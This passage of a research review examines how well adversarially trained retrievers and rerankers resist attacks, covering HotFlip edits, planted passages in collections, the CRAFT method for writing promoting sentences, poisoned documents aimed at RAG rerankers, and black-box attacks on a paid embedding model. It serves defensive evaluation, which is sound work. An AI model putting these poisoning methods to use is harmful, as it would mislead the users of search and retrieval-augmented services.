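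The training helped, and the average number of steps shows how much better than the success rate does. In the larger search, that average rose from 62.7 to 263. Success rates near 100% can hide real differences between models, as they do in the HotFlip column of the retriever results, while step counts reveal them. Reporting both measures also makes it harder to choose, even by accident, the one budget that makes a defence look best.

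The number of planted passages has a similar effect. Li and colleagues planted either 10 or 50 passages in each collection. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the largest Qwen3 retriever looked nearly immune with 10 planted passages, ranking one in the top 20 for only 0.8% of queries. With 50, that share rose to 11.0%. For BGE-M3, it rose from 22.7% to 55.0%.

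Searching more takes an attacker only computer time, so a tester should keep increasing search effort until the success rate stops rising. But a moderator or filter might notice changed words and planted passages, so a real attacker may have to limit them. For those, it makes more sense to report the success rate at several limits and let readers pick the one that fits their system. The two searches above differ in both how widely they search and how many edits they make, so comparing them doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the increase.

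### Attacks left out of training

None of the six methods trained on masked-model swaps, so these swaps partly test how well the training protects against new attacks. Combined training made string edits take 2.2 to 2.8 times as many steps, depending on the type of model. Masked-model swaps took only 1.3 to 1.7 times as many, and their success rate hardly changed. Some of these successes may not be failures of the model, though, because Tamber and colleagues point out that the swaps can be valid in context. A passage about trees that is rewritten to discuss coffee does become at least slightly more relevant to a question about caffeine.

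Attacks that insert fluent, relevant sentences are further from anything in the training. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) developed one called CRAFT, which works without access to the ranker's weights. They show a language model the top results for a query and have it write sentences that might promote a chosen document. They insert each sentence at several positions, record how far the document moves in the ranking, and let the model revise its attempts. They then train the language model on the sentences that worked, and train it further to prefer the more effective ones. The trained model can then write a promoting sentence for a new query in one pass, without sending test queries to the ranker.

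CRAFT moved a large share of its target documents into the top ten and worked on embedding-based rankers, rerankers and rankers built on large language models. Injection training might not help against it, because that training penalises a model when inserting an unrelated sentence or the query itself raises a passage's score. CRAFT's sentences instead connect the document to the query, and a ranker that gave no weight to such sentences would also miss the ones that make legitimate documents relevant.

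Attackers of retrieval-augmented generation have also begun to plan for rerankers. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) describes an attack in which a language model drafts a poisoned document according to four rules, and a second stage refines the draft with small edits. The first stage also works alone, for attackers who cannot see inside the system. Nobody appears to have published a test of either this attack or CRAFT on the hardened models of Tamber and colleagues, and no independent replication of their results appears to have been published by December 2026. Tamber and colleagues also did not test their models against GASLITE, the strongest of the planted-passage attacks described earlier.

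#### Stronger and adaptive attacks

A test can also be too weak because its search algorithm is out of date. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, compared 14 algorithms that search for text to fool a model, giving each the same compute budget. Against large language models, basic HotFlip came last at every budget. They then tested planted passages against four embedding models, the kind that dense retrievers use. The ranking was similar, with a correlation of 0.94, and PAL and MAC, newer relatives of HotFlip, did best. Tamber and colleagues added a beam search to HotFlip, which probably makes it stronger than the basic version, but a better algorithm might need fewer steps than they report.

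Keeping the weights private doesn't rule out a strong attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked an OpenAI embedding model, which outsiders can reach only through a paid interface, with a random search that other researchers had designed for large language models. They repeated their Harry Potter test with ten planted passages and, for comparison, ran a gradient-based attack on E5, an open model. On both models, a planted passage reached the top ten for 72% to 76% of the unseen questions.

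An adaptive attacker would also choose whichever method the training had neglected, or mix several. By AutoAttack's standard, which requires every attack to fail, combined training did not help the retriever, because HotFlip and the masked-model swaps each succeeded on every passage before and after. For the reranker, the most successful single attack worked 97.9% of the time after ordinary training, 94.5% after combined training and 91.4% after training on HotFlip swaps alone. These figures probably understate the danger, because an attacker who tried several attacks on the same passage would succeed at least as often. An attacker could also inject a sentence and then swap words inside it, which the tests did not include.

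### Whether ordinary ranking suffers

Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on clean pictures, but here it mostly left ranking quality the same or slightly better. Combined training raised the average by 0.7 points for the retriever and 0.9 for the reranker. A defender unsure about the robustness gains therefore risks little ranking quality by trying it. The training examples may act partly as extra data, which would fit the earlier finding that FGSM training improved retrieval on ordinary queries.

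An average over many collections can hide a serious loss on one of them. Combined training improved the retriever on eight test sets and made it worse on four, and nearly half of the net gain came from Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about the climate. The problem is clearer with the strongest one-step PGD training, which raised the retriever's average from 57.0 to 57.3 but lowered its score on Natural Questions from 51.6 to 42.5. That retriever would have been much worse for a service that answers questions from Wikipedia.
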